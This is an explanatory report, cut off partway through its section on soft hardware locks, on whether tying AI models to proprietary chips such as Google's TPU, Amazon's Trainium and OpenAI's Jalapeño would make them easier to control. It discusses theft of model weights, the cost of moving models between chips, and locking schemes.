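# Would AI models that run only on specialized proprietary chips be easier to control?

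## What does it mean for a model to run only on certain chips?

An AI model such as Claude, Gemini or GPT consists of a very large file of numbers and the software that uses them. With enough engineering, most models can run on several makes of chip. A chip-bound model works, or works well, only on particular ones. Sometimes this happens because a company built its software around hardware it already owned, and sometimes it is deliberate. Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024), in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, proposed tying a model to approved hardware so that a stolen copy would be of little use. AI companies have also begun to design their own chips, such as Jalapeño, which OpenAI (2026) unveiled in June. Whether such chips would make advanced AI easier to control depends on how hard it would be to run the models on other hardware, and on who is trying to control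 them.

### Weights, training and inference

The numbers in the file are the model's weights. A model cuts its input into short pieces called tokens, turns them into numbers, and then multiplies and adds its way to an answer. The basic step is a weighted sum:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The x's are the inputs, the w's are weights, and y goes on to the next step. A large model computes an enormous number of these sums for every token it produces.

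During training, the developer runs huge amounts of data through the model and repeatedly adjusts its weights to improve its predictions. Inference uses the finished weights to produce answers, and it is far cheaper. The research organization RAND (2024) cited reports that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, and put inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens. This gap makes weights worth stealing. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only computing power for inference and the model's architecture (the layout of its layers), which the weights themselves may reveal. Restricting a model to certain chips is an attempt to add a third requirement, access to those chips.

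The computing power comes from accelerators, chips that do this arithmetic quickly. An ordinary processor, or CPU, fetches values from memory, calculates, and writes the result back, and accessing memory takes longer than the arithmetic. A GPU, the kind of accelerator that Nvidia and AMD sell, has thousands of arithmetic units working at once, which makes it roughly ten times faster than a CPU on a typical training job, according to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*. Google's accelerator, the Tensor Processing Unit or TPU, is more specialized. It has grids of 128 by 128 or 256 by 256 units, each of which multiplies, adds, and passes its result directly to a neighbouring unit. The chip loads weights into the grid and streams data through it, and the finished sums come out at the far side without any memory access along the way.

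Training and inference place different demands on a chip, and designers have started to build separate chips for each. Google's eighth-generation TPUs include one for training and one for inference. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, describe a training chip that connects in groups of 9,600 and an inference chip with three times as much on-chip memory. Either can do other work, but Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that the split improves efficiency. OpenAI's Jalapeño is more restricted. It handles only inference, whereas Nvidia's Rubin handles both jobs, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Broadcom debut custom Jalapeño chip for AI inference* (2026). Any model that OpenAI serves on Jalapeño must be trained on another chip, so OpenAI still relies heavily on Nvidia and other suppliers, as Axios noted in *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy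 performance* (2026).

### Between the weights and the chip

A weight file needs several layers of software to run on a chip. In practice, most of what ties a model to a particular chip is in that software.

The top layer is the model code, which sets out the sequence of operations, usually in a general framework such as PyTorch or JAX. A compiler, such as Google's XLA, translates this code into instructions for one type of chip. For the operations that take up most of the running time, engineers often write kernels themselves rather than rely on the compiler. Kernels are small routines closely fitted to the memory and arithmetic units of one chip. Google supplies a language called Pallas for writing them. On Nvidia's GPUs, engineers do the equivalent work through a software platform called CUDA. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), written for the US Congress by its commission on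 economic and security relations with China, calls CUDA the de facto standard for AI.

The top layer is easy to move from one kind of chip to another. Gupta and Mugazambi tell customers that they can bring existing PyTorch models to TPUs unchanged. The lower layers, however, don't carry over. Anthropic trains and serves Claude on four families of chip, and its co-founder Tom Brown said in a video for investors, which Willison (2026) transcribed, that each needs "its own tailored software stack". Mistakes in these layers can degrade a model's output even when its weights are sound. InfoQ (2025) reported that a hidden bug in the XLA compiler for TPUs affected requests to one Claude model for almost two weeks in 2025.

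Number formats also tie a model to certain chips. A computer can store each weight in 16 bits, which allow 65,536 different values, or in four bits, which allow only 16. A model with a trillion weights fills two terabytes at 16 bits and half a terabyte at four. Google's newest inference chip has 288 gigabytes of main memory, so those weights would need seven chips at 16 bits and two at four. Developers therefore have good reason to store weights in fewer bits, which is called quantization. But a chip gets the full benefit only if its circuits handle the smaller format directly. Clifford and colleagues compared ten accelerators and found that all of them supported 16-bit floating-point numbers in some form, while only two supported 4-bit integers. A chip that lacks a format can imitate it in software, but this is often several orders of magnitude less efficient. Even when two chips share a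 format, the same operation can give slightly different results on each.

### Specialized, proprietary, or fitted with controls

People who use the phrase "specialized proprietary chip" often have a third property in mind, that someone can control what the chip does. A chip can have some of these properties without the others.

The narrower the range of work a chip does, the more specialized it is. The most specialized chips are application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), such as the TPU, which cannot run a word processor. A chip is proprietary when one company controls its design, software and supply. Control features are parts of a chip or its firmware that report on or limit its use. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) calls them hardware-enabled mechanisms and gives mostly everyday examples, such as the circuitry that stops an iPhone from installing unauthorized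 apps. Two of these features recur in debates about AI. A trusted execution environment is a protected area that hides data and code from the machine's operator while they are in use. Attestation is a signed proof from the chip of its identity and the software it is running.

Google's Axion processor is proprietary but not specialized, because it is a general-purpose CPU that Google designed itself. Cerebras makes a specialized AI chip that outside companies, including OpenAI, use. Nvidia's H100, a programmable GPU on general sale, has a trusted execution environment, the feature most useful for locking a model down. In 2024, the specialized chips from Google, Groq and Cerebras had none, according to a comparison by Clifford and colleagues. However, that comparison looked at only this feature and used an older version of Google's chip, the TPU. CNAS notes that Google does use a hardware mechanism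 to check remotely that chips in its data centres have not been compromised.

"Proprietary" is also a matter of degree. Nvidia owns its designs and CUDA but sells the chips. Google rents TPUs to cloud customers, who can run whatever code they like on them. Owning a chip also doesn't tie a model to it. OpenAI says it designed Jalapeño to work with all large language models, including those of other companies, and its own GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark model has run on early samples of the chip while serving customers on specialized chips from another designer, Cerebras, according to The Decoder.

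### Five ways to bind a model to a chip

The ties below are listed from weakest to strongest, based on how much trouble each would cause someone who obtained the model in its deployed form.

1. **Only one operator has the chips.** The weights are ordinary and would run elsewhere after porting, that is, after engineers adapt the software to a different chip.
2. **The software suits only those chips.** The operator has written its kernels and settings for one type of hardware, and anyone who moves the model must redo that work or accept a slower model.
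3. **The weights are in a form that suits only those chips.** The developer stores them in a number format, or with a pattern of zeros, that other chips handle slowly or inaccurately.
4. **The weights are encrypted to a key in the chip.** Any other chip sees only scrambled numbers.
5. **The weights are part of the circuit.** The manufacturer builds them into the silicon, and the customer receives a chip and no weight file at all.

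The first two can arise without anyone intending them, and the second is weakening. Anthropic said in November 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had got part of the inference work for one model running on a new AMD chip in about three days. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*, compares that with up to 12 months previously. The other three require a deliberate decision. Even the strongest protects only the copy it covers. The original weights exist before the developer locks the model or builds it into silicon, and a thief can target those instead unless the developer guards or destroys them.

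### What "easier to control" could mean

Most directly, it could mean that stolen weights are useless to anyone who lacks those chips. RAND warned that theft would give an attacker a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse" the model, and counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked permanently.

Restricting a model to certain chips does not directly prevent misuse that involves no theft, and much misuse is of this kind. For example, someone may open an account and ask for help with a cyberattack. The chip performs the same multiplications for that request as for any other, so blocking it depends on the filtering and monitoring that the operator runs around the model. A chip restriction could still help indirectly by keeping the model on the operator's chips, where its filters apply. Clifford and colleagues observe that companies which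 serve a model from their own machines can apply such filters, whereas computation on users' devices usually gets less checking. How much this helps depends on how well the filters work.

Control could also mean slowing the spread of advanced capability to new actors. Capability can spread through theft or through distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger one. USCC notes that the student usually remains weaker, but its developer never needs the original weights or the chip they run on. A competitor can also train a comparable model from scratch, and CNAS points out that the amount of hardware needed for any given capability falls over time.

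Finally, governments or other outsiders might want to verify and enforce rules, in which case the chip's owner may be the one being controlled. CNAS wrote in 2024 that US officials had no reliable way to know who held AI chips after export. It described remedies including chips that confirm roughly where they are by exchanging signals with known servers, and chips that stop working when a licence runs out. Both depend on control features that outsiders trust. Neither requires a specialized chip, and a design that only its owner can inspect might work well against theft but poorly for outside verification and enforcement.

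A rival claim is that tying models to proprietary chips would mainly protect the firms that own the chips. The companies' own accounts lend this some support. In announcing Jalapeño, OpenAI describes a "full-stack advantage" and gives speed, reliability and cost as its reasons for the chip, without mentioning theft or misuse. Clifford and colleagues begin with protecting valuable intellectual property and raise governance as a second concern. A safeguard can be real even if its motive is commercial, and RAND observes that companies have always had business reasons to secure their models. But tying a model to certain chips would stop customers who want to take it to a cheaper supplier as well as thieves, though only the thieves endanger the public.

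## Are today's leading models tied to one company's chips?

Most of today's leading models are not tied to one company's chips. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from four companies. OpenAI uses or has ordered chips from at least four suppliers and is adding one of its own design. Google's Gemini probably comes closest to depending on a single company's hardware, but in 2026 Google began selling that hardware to other firms. Proprietary chips now do much of the computing for frontier AI, but usually alongside chips that anyone with enough money can buy.

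### Anthropic's four kinds of chip

Anthropic does not make chips and mostly rents them, although it confirmed in August 2026 that it was looking into building one, according to Axios. It has committed at least $542 billion to future computing, according to its stock-market prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

A good part of this goes on proprietary chips. In October 2025 Anthropic announced an expansion worth tens of billions of dollars, in which it would use up to one million of Google's TPUs. It expected the expansion to provide well over a gigawatt of capacity in 2026. (AI companies measure computing capacity by the electricity it draws, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) In April 2026 it signed up for "multiple gigawatts" more from Google and the chip company Broadcom, starting in 2027 (Anthropic,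 2026). The investment firm InterCapital puts this second deal at about 3.5 gigawatts through 2031.

Amazon's accelerator, Trainium, is just as important to Anthropic. In the same month, Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years to Amazon's technology, for up to five gigawatts of new capacity. The agreement covers three generations of Trainium, with an option on later ones. Anthropic was already training and serving Claude on more than one million Trainium2 chips.

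Anthropic also buys GPUs. In July 2026, AMD agreed to supply it with up to two gigawatts of them, with the first gigawatt to start arriving in the first half of 2027. Anthropic was already using an earlier AMD GPU. It gets access to Nvidia GPUs through SpaceX and other suppliers. Forlini describes a series of deals, signed between May and October 2026, that give Anthropic access to as much as $120.5 billion worth of computing on SpaceX's Nvidia chips through 2029.

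If all these deals reach their maximum, Amazon will supply about five gigawatts, Google about four and a half, and AMD two. No single kind of chip would make up half the total, even before counting Nvidia's share. The total is rough because the deals run on different timetables and one figure is an outside estimate, but Anthropic is clearly spreading Claude across several companies' hardware.

Training, like inference, is spread across several companies' chips. Semafor reported in March 2025 that Anthropic had trained its earlier Claude models on Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs and had agreed to train the next one on Amazon's Trainium chips.

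This flexibility is expensive. Anthropic built software that decides which jobs to run on which chips across its cloud providers, and Forlini quotes the company as saying this took "years of significant investment". Anthropic has a strong reason to make that investment, because its main cloud suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are also its investors, customers and competitors. It warns in the prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". If Google did that, Anthropic could not move a model that ran only on TPUs to another supplier's chips.

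### Google starts to sell the TPU

The TPU is the best-known example of a chip that one company kept to itself. Google developed it for its own data centres in the 2010s and later rented it to cloud customers. Until recently, most outsiders could use TPUs only by renting them this way. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) quotes Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, telling investors in October 2026, "In the past, you could use TPUs in our cloud." Google now also installs complete TPU systems in customers' own buildings.

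Alphabet, Google's parent company, first recorded revenue from TPU systems delivered to customers' data centres in the second quarter of 2026, according to its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, whom the investor Tunguz quotes. The amounts were small at first, and Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker* reports that she told investors the vast majority of revenue from the existing agreements would come in 2027. By the third quarter, according to Haranas, these sales were already "a meaningful contributor" to growth. Google Cloud had more than 100 significant TPU customers, and Google had arranged for Oracle and another infrastructure company, Crux AI, to offer TPU systems to their customers.

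Forecasts for the next two years are much larger. A Morgan Stanley analyst cited in IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* expects sales of TPU systems to rise from 0.3 gigawatts in the last six months of 2026 to 3.2 gigawatts the following year and 4.2 in 2028. (The same article calls the TPU named Ironwood the eighth generation, but Google counts it as the seventh.)

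Google has less oversight of TPUs in another company's building than of those in its own cloud. When customers could use TPUs only through Google's cloud, anyone who stole weights and software prepared for TPUs would have had to rent from Google to run them unchanged, and Google could check who its customers were and cut off their access. If the Morgan Stanley forecast is right, other companies' buildings will hold nearly eight gigawatts of TPU systems by the end of 2028. Google will then no longer control all access to TPUs, even though their design will still be proprietary.

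Google does not rely on TPUs alone. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026), Alphabet's chief executive said that Google Cloud offers Nvidia's accelerators alongside its own, with software that lets customers move work between the two. According to Constellation Research, he also told investors that strong demand from cloud customers had led Alphabet to serve models on both TPUs and GPUs, though Gemini may not be among those models. He added that developing Google's own frontier models takes priority in allocating TPUs, so Gemini may depend on them considerably. If so, the reason is Google's choice about where to use its best hardware, and nothing in his remarks suggests a technical barrier. Google's smaller Gemma models, which people have downloaded more than 900 million times, can run on users' own devices.

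### OpenAI's Jalapeño

OpenAI's first chip looks at first like a move in the other direction, towards models that run on their maker's own hardware. According to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026), OpenAI did the core design itself, Broadcom handled the detailed silicon work and the networking, and Celestica worked on the boards and racks. OpenAI tailored the chip to how its own services run.

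OpenAI says it took Jalapeño from initial design to tape-out, the point at which a finished design goes to the factory, in nine months, with help from its own AI models. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), who visited OpenAI's labs and tested the chip, count from when OpenAI began hiring the team and arrive at about 16 months. Both figures are below the 18 months to two years that Tom's Hardware gives as typical for designing such a chip from scratch. Tom's Hardware also points out that Broadcom saves time by reusing parts of its earlier designs. A rich developer can therefore get a chip suited to its models fairly quickly. It could presumably build locks into one on a similar timescale, though OpenAI has announced none for Jalapeño.

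Two months after the unveiling, OpenAI published results to support its statement that Jalapeño also suits other companies' models. *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the chip ran three models with public weights: OpenAI's own GPT-OSS 120B, and DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5, both from Chinese developers. None of them had been part of the original plan for the chip. Each model family needed new kernels, and OpenAI's engineers, working with the company's coding agent, got all three models to high performance within two months.

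The same results give a rough idea of how much efficiency is lost when a model runs on a less suitable chip. OpenAI compared Jalapeño with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 on the same three models. Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput, and 2.1 to 4.1 times as much in fast, interactive use. OpenAI says the gap was wider still on its own frontier models, but gives no figures. These differences are big for a company that serves hundreds of millions of people, but would matter much less to a thief. A stolen model would still work on Nvidia's chips, though it might need up to twice the power for the same output, or about four times for very quick answers.

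OpenAI also plans to keep running its models on other hardware. It already serves GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark on Cerebras chips. Axios reports that OpenAI expects only a limited number of Jalapeño systems in 2026, and that its head of hardware, Richard Ho, said it would keep using Cerebras, Nvidia and AMD as suppliers. The AMD deal is for up to six gigawatts, according to the press release that Wccftech reprinted. Perloff reports in *Amazon's Nvidia Alternative Starts Winning Over AI Developers* that OpenAI has also committed to renting large amounts of Trainium capacity from Amazon.

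### Who uses whose chips

Meta and Microsoft also have their own accelerators, MTIA and Maia, and both are buying GPUs in bulk. Meta's agreement with AMD is for six gigawatts of GPUs. AMD (2026) announced in July that Microsoft will use AMD's new Helios racks to run frontier models for itself and its customers. According to AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026), OpenAI expects its first Helios racks in the last quarter of 2026, and Meta has begun testing its workloads on Helios.

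| Developer | Chips it controls | Chips that other companies control |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None so far | Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia and AMD GPUs |
| OpenAI | Jalapeño (inference only, first systems due by the end of 2026) | Nvidia and AMD GPUs, Cerebras chips, Amazon's Trainium |
| Google | TPU | Nvidia GPUs |
| Meta | MTIA | AMD GPUs, among others |
| Microsoft | Maia | AMD GPUs, among others |

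In the table, the company that "controls" a chip is the one that designs and supplies it, which is often not the company that houses it. For instance, SpaceX owns and operates some of the Nvidia chips that Anthropic uses. A model can also depend heavily on proprietary chips that its developer doesn't control, as Anthropic's models do. If Google or Amazon added restrictions to their chips, they would decide how those restrictions worked, and Anthropic would have to negotiate.

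### The reasons companies give

The companies explain their choice of chips mainly by cost and supply. Kurian attributed Anthropic's choice of TPUs to "strong price-performance and efficiency". Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that its chips offer high performance at much lower cost. Anthropic says that using several kinds of chip lets it match each job to the most suitable one and makes its service more resilient. According to Axios, OpenAI wanted more capacity, lower costs and less dependence on Nvidia. Amazon had similar motives for building up Annapurna Labs, the subsidiary that designs Trainium. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's GPUs cost up to $40,000 each and that a single data centre might need tens of thousands of them. It also said that designing its own chips gives Amazon "greater control", which in context seems to mean control over its supply and what it can offer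 customers.

Security comes up once in these statements, when Amazon says in its account of the five-gigawatt deal that Anthropic will benefit from the "scale, cost-efficiency, and security of AWS", Amazon's cloud service. Amazon is describing its cloud in general, so we learn little about Trainium from this. No developer says in these statements that it chose a custom chip to make its weights harder to steal or its models harder to misuse. A developer might have such a reason and not disclose it, but the developers' purchases don't look like those of firms trying to confine their models to particular hardware.

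If anything, buying from many suppliers makes a model's weights harder to protect. The weights must be wherever the model runs, so each additional supplier means more data centres with a usable copy, more staff with some kind of access, and another set of software to secure. Anthropic offers Claude through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft and also runs it on SpaceX's machines. It may well have strong protections in all of these places, but a company mainly concerned about theft would probably choose fewer of them.

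### The ties that exist in practice

Only the weaker of the five kinds of tie described earlier are visible in today's leading models. Some chips are available to just one operator. OpenAI plans to put Jalapeño into its own computing infrastructure, and until recently most TPUs were in a similar position. But no developer has announced a frontier model that will run only on such a chip. Software tailored to one kind of hardware is very common, and Anthropic handles this by maintaining four sets of it.

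Number formats may tie some deployed copies to particular chips, though the industry seems to be converging on common formats. OpenAI lists a single 4-bit format, MXFP4, for its comparisons of Jalapeño with Nvidia's GB300 on DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5. The two strongest ties are encrypting a frontier model's weights to a key in the hardware and building the weights into the silicon. None of the announcements about these chips mentions either.

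So a thief who obtained Claude or GPT today would not need a proprietary chip. Both developers use Nvidia's GPUs, which are on general sale, and have already made their models run well on them. To change this, a developer would have to stop using those GPUs for its best models, or at least lock the copies that run on them. Giving up the GPUs would be a major sacrifice at present, because computing capacity is scarce. Pichai says that Google remains short of it, and Anthropic's prospectus lists failure to secure enough as a significant risk to the business. Few companies short of capacity would turn down usable chips to make a stolen model less convenient to run.

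## How hard is it to move a model to different chips?

Most models can run on a different kind of chip once engineers adapt the software, and AI coding tools have made that job much quicker. Making a model run cheaply and without subtle errors on the new chip is harder. A company with millions of customers has to do this, but someone who needs only a few copies of a stolen model often doesn't.

### Why weights travel better than software

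A weight of 0.37 on a TPU is still 0.37 on a GPU, and the model has to compute the same sums on either chip.

Chips differ in how they carry out a model's operations. Each chip needs its own kernels, favours certain number formats, and has memory of a particular size and speed. Engineers cut large tables of weights into blocks that fit that memory. The links between chips also vary, which matters because chips that share a large model must exchange results for every token. For example, the developers of a serving program called Tokasaurus designed it for GPUs without NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips. One common way of dividing up a model would have lost a lot of time on those GPUs' slower links.

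The AI researcher Sam Stevens, who gives this example, spent several years of his PhD trying to write code that would run equally efficiently on any system. He gave up and now designs his experiments for specific hardware.

Even on a single kind of chip, much of a model's speed depends on software. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, estimate as a rule of thumb that training on Nvidia's GPUs achieves about 30% of their theoretical peak performance, and they attribute much of the gap to software and compilers. They add that Google keeps its best TPU tools to itself, so outsiders get weaker performance at first. Anthropic can make up for this because it employs former Google compiler experts and has the resources to write its own kernels.

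### How much broke in 2023

Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023), in *The Grand Illusion*, measured how well machine-learning software moved between GPUs and TPUs. They tested just over 60 functions (building blocks, such as sorting a list of numbers) from each of three popular frameworks, PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX. On a TPU, 44% of the PyTorch functions failed completely or partly, against about 8% on a GPU. Of those that did run on the TPU, 81.4% took more than ten times as long as on the GPU. One sorting function took a fraction of a millisecond on the GPU and nearly a second on the TPU.

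JAX did much better on the same TPU. Only 3% of its functions failed, and 92% ran faster than on the GPU. Google had designed JAX with TPUs in mind, whereas PyTorch's support for them came later, in a separate library. In all three frameworks, functions failed most often because nobody had written the routine for that chip. So the barrier in 2023 was mostly a lack of software, which engineers can write if they have funding.

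A whole model would probably slow down less than these results suggest. Mince and colleagues tested short, isolated functions, where moving data and compiling code take up a large share of the time, and they acknowledge that long training runs could behave differently.

The software has also improved since. In October 2026 Google and Meta released TorchTPU, which lets PyTorch use TPUs more directly. *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents* (Sun, Uchôa and Assunção, 2026) used it to fine-tune GPT-2, a small and old language model. Training on one TPU finished 1.86 times faster than on an Nvidia L4 GPU and cost 25% less, with accuracy 0.16 percentage points lower. This was a single run on modest chips, but it contrasts with 2023, when every PyTorch function that ran on both GPUs and TPUs was slower on the TPU.

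### The LLaMA leak

The best-known case of leaked weights running on unintended hardware also dates from 2023. That February, Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied for access. Meta had trained the largest version on 2,048 of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. About a week after the release, someone posted a download link for the weights on the forum 4chan. Within another week or so, developer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that ran the smallest version on a MacBook's ordinary processor. Other volunteers soon had it running, very slowly, on a phone and on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer the size of a credit card.

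Quantization made this possible. The smallest LLaMA takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only about 3.5 at four bits, which fits in a laptop's memory. The volunteers accepted a slightly worse and much slower model to run it at home.

They also had advantages that someone with a stolen copy of Claude or GPT would lack. Meta had published a paper describing LLaMA's architecture and released code for running it, so nobody had to work out how the weights fitted together. The models were small, and hundreds of people could work on the problem in public. Still, the weights could run without the kind of expensive GPU cluster they were trained on.

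### Running Claude on three kinds of chip

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic was then running the model on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. On 17 September it published a postmortem that traced the complaints to three faults.

One of the three issues was a routing error unrelated to the chips. It sent some requests to servers set up for longer inputs, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to InfoQ. The other two arose on TPUs. One came from a wrong setting on the TPU servers, which sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes English answers containing Thai or Chinese characters.

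The remaining fault, the hidden bug in the XLA compiler, shows how a difference in number formats can damage a model's output. Claude's software calculated the probability of each possible next token in 16-bit numbers. The TPU's circuits for this kind of work use 32 bits, so the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits to save time. Different steps could then produce different results for which token was most likely, and the software sometimes excluded the best one. Anthropic's engineers had worked around a related problem in December 2024. Removing the workaround the following August exposed a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic eventually replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, which was slightly less efficient.

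Anthropic's tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Philipp Schmid, an engineer at Google DeepMind quoted by InfoQ, wondered whether flexibility over hardware was "truly worth the hit to development speed and customer experience". Such faults are serious for a company that promises the same quality on every platform, but a thief would probably mind them less, since a model that occasionally picks a wrong word is still useful for most purposes.

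### AI that writes chip code

Claude Mythos Preview's three-day start on a new AMD chip is one sign that AI can take over much of this engineering. AMD and Anthropic are building on it. Under an agreement that AMD announced in July 2026, the two companies will use Claude for several years to tune software for AMD's GPUs and to develop ROCm, AMD's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA. AMD also launched ROCm.ai, which helps coding agents such as Claude and OpenAI's Codex program its chips. (A coding agent is an AI model that writes code, runs it, and corrects its own mistakes.)

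Independent measurements are encouraging but less consistent. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on writing the same 110 routines for six kinds of chip, with a 30-minute limit for each routine. Four of the chips were from Nvidia and the Chinese makers Moore Threads, Hygon and Iluvatar CoreX. The paper doesn't name the makers of the other two. The table gives the results for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6. A speed of 1 means the AI's correct routines were on average as fast as the existing ones for that chip.

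| Chip | Routines correct | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 92% | 0.86 |
| Moore Threads | 93% | 0.80 |
| Hygon | 88% | 0.87 |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 83% | 0.83 |
| Anonymous platform A | 89% | 0.18 |
| Anonymous platform B | 96% | 0.89 |

On five of the six chips, Claude Opus 4.6 got most routines right, and they ran at a little under the normal speed. On platform A the routines worked but were more than five times slower than the existing ones. Working on chips other than Nvidia's also took between 1.27 and 2.06 times as many tokens. Other systems did worse. AutoKernel, a specialized agent running the Chinese model GLM-5.0, fell from 87% correct on Nvidia to 25% on Iluvatar CoreX. Anthropic had released a newer model than Opus 4.6 by late 2026, so these figures probably understate what a current one can do.

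Some narrower results are consistent with this. *AKG kernel Agent* (2025), from researchers at Huawei and Hunan University, reports that their system wrote routines for GPUs and NPUs (another type of AI accelerator) that averaged 1.46 times the speed of PyTorch's basic versions, a fairly easy baseline to beat. *Making LLMs Optimize Multi-Scenario CUDA Kernels Like Experts* (2026) compares AI-written code for Nvidia's chips with manually tuned libraries, a harder baseline, and reports that the code was competitive in several cases.

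Moving an entire project involves more than writing routines. Sun and colleagues had Claude Code, running the newer Claude Opus 5.5, move ten small research projects from Nvidia GPUs to TPUs. Eight still worked as intended, or at least matched the original code's results on a GPU. Tokens cost $2 to $23 per project, and the agent's median working time was under two hours. It needed human help an average of 2.4 times per project. Of its 70 attempts, 53 failed, and about half of the failures produced no error message.

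In a separate test, the agent moved one project to four TPU chips at once. The program ran to the end and the agent reported success, but accuracy had fallen from 86.53% to 84.89%, probably because each chip limited the size of its own training adjustments before the chips averaged them, whereas the GPU had applied the limit once for all the data together. On a single TPU chip, the same project matched the GPU almost exactly. All ten projects could fit on one small chip, so a frontier model spread across dozens of chips would have many more places where errors like this could go unnoticed. However, this error occurred in training, and someone who already has the finished weights only needs inference.

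### What inefficiency costs a company and a thief

A model with a trillion weights, each stored in 8 bits (one byte), needs 1,000 gigabytes of memory for the weights alone. Google's Ironwood TPU has 192 gigabytes, which Patel and colleagues say is the same as Nvidia's GB200, so the model needs at least six of either chip. Six chips have 1,152 gigabytes in total, which leaves about 150 to keep track of conversations in progress, though more would be better for a busy service.

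Now suppose a thief has only unsuitable chips, with the same memory but a fifth of the efficiency. Six of them still hold the model, and it gives the same answers, but at a fifth of the rate. Matching the original output takes about 30 chips. A fivefold gap is larger than the one between Jalapeño and Nvidia's chips in OpenAI's tests, and close to the slowdown that Zang and colleagues found on platform A.

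If a user needs n suitable chips and the others are k times less efficient, using the others takes (k − 1) × n extra chips. Here k is 5. The table compares small users with a company that needs 10,000 times the output of one six-chip group. It uses a price of $40,000 per chip, the top of the range that Fortune gave for Nvidia's GPUs.

| User | Suitable chips | Unsuitable chips | Cost of the extra chips |
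|---|---|---|---|
| Small group that accepts slower output | 6 | 6 | None |
| Small group that wants full output | 6 | 30 | About $1 million |
| Large service | 60,000 | 300,000 | About $9.6 billion |

Both the service and the small group that wants full output pay five times as much as they would on suitable chips. But the service would have to find another 240,000 chips, plus buildings and electricity for them, when the big developers are already short of capacity. The small group needs 24 more, or can wait longer for its answers. An attacker who wanted to run thousands of copies at once would have a supply problem closer to the company's.

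Engineering costs, by contrast, weigh most on small users. A company can spread the cost of adapting its software over all its customers, while a small group running a few copies of a model has to bear all of it. If the work took a team of specialists a year, it would deter many thieves whatever the price of chips. AI coding agents are reducing this cost, which weakens this part of the barrier.

### Are the weights worth much without the rest of the system?

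A defender of chip restrictions could reply that weights are now only one part of a frontier system. Anthropic divides each model across tens of chips, and a thief who copied only the weights would lack the software that makes those chips work together. A field study of large models on Huawei's Ascend accelerators, quoted by Sun and colleagues, found that the total cost was "dominated by engineering effort" rather than by the price of the hardware.

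Serving software is hard to recreate. Besides ordinary routines, Zang and colleagues tested 50 from vLLM, a widely used free program for serving language models. Even on Nvidia's chips, Claude Code got 68% of the vLLM routines right, compared with 92% of the ordinary ones. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.0 both failed to write the same 13, whichever of two coding agents they used. These included routines for managing the memory of many conversations at once and for doing arithmetic on quantized weights. New architectures add to the difficulty. DeepSeek V4, for instance, uses a form of attention (the step in which a model relates tokens to one another) that needs its own kernels.

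But much of this software exists to make the model faster and cheaper to run. Without careful memory management, a chip can handle fewer conversations at once, but each can still get the same answers. Someone running a few copies could use simpler code and accept the loss of speed. Free serving programs would also save much of the work. AMD says two of them, vLLM and SGLang, already run on its newest GPUs. An intruder who can reach the weights may well be able to copy the serving code too, which is far smaller.

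A secret architecture is a more serious obstacle. OpenAI's engineers had public code and descriptions to work from when they adapted Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek R1 to Jalapeño. Someone who stole a closed model's weights might first have to reconstruct any parts of its design that couldn't be inferred from the weights.

The argument about the whole system therefore applies most strongly to a rival company that wants to sell a stolen model to millions of people, because it would need efficient versions of most of the missing software. The argument is much weaker for a small group that wants the model's abilities for its own use. A government with skilled engineers could probably rebuild what it lacked, given time. The delay would still be a disadvantage, because newer models would appear in the meantime, but coding agents are shortening that delay.

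## Can a model be made to work only on chosen chips?

Researchers have made models work only on chosen chips, but the models in their published tests were far smaller than Claude, GPT or Gemini. Some schemes alter the weights so that they give good answers only on the right hardware. Others encrypt the weights and send the key only to a chip that can prove its identity and show what software it is running, a process called attestation. Google Cloud already sells protection based on encryption and attestation on Nvidia's GPUs, which are on general sale.

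### Soft locks

Clifford and colleagues divide locks into soft and hard. A soft-locked model still runs on unauthorized hardware, but much more slowly or with worse answers. A hard-locked model does no better than random guessing on that hardware. On authorized hardware, both should behave almost exactly like the original.

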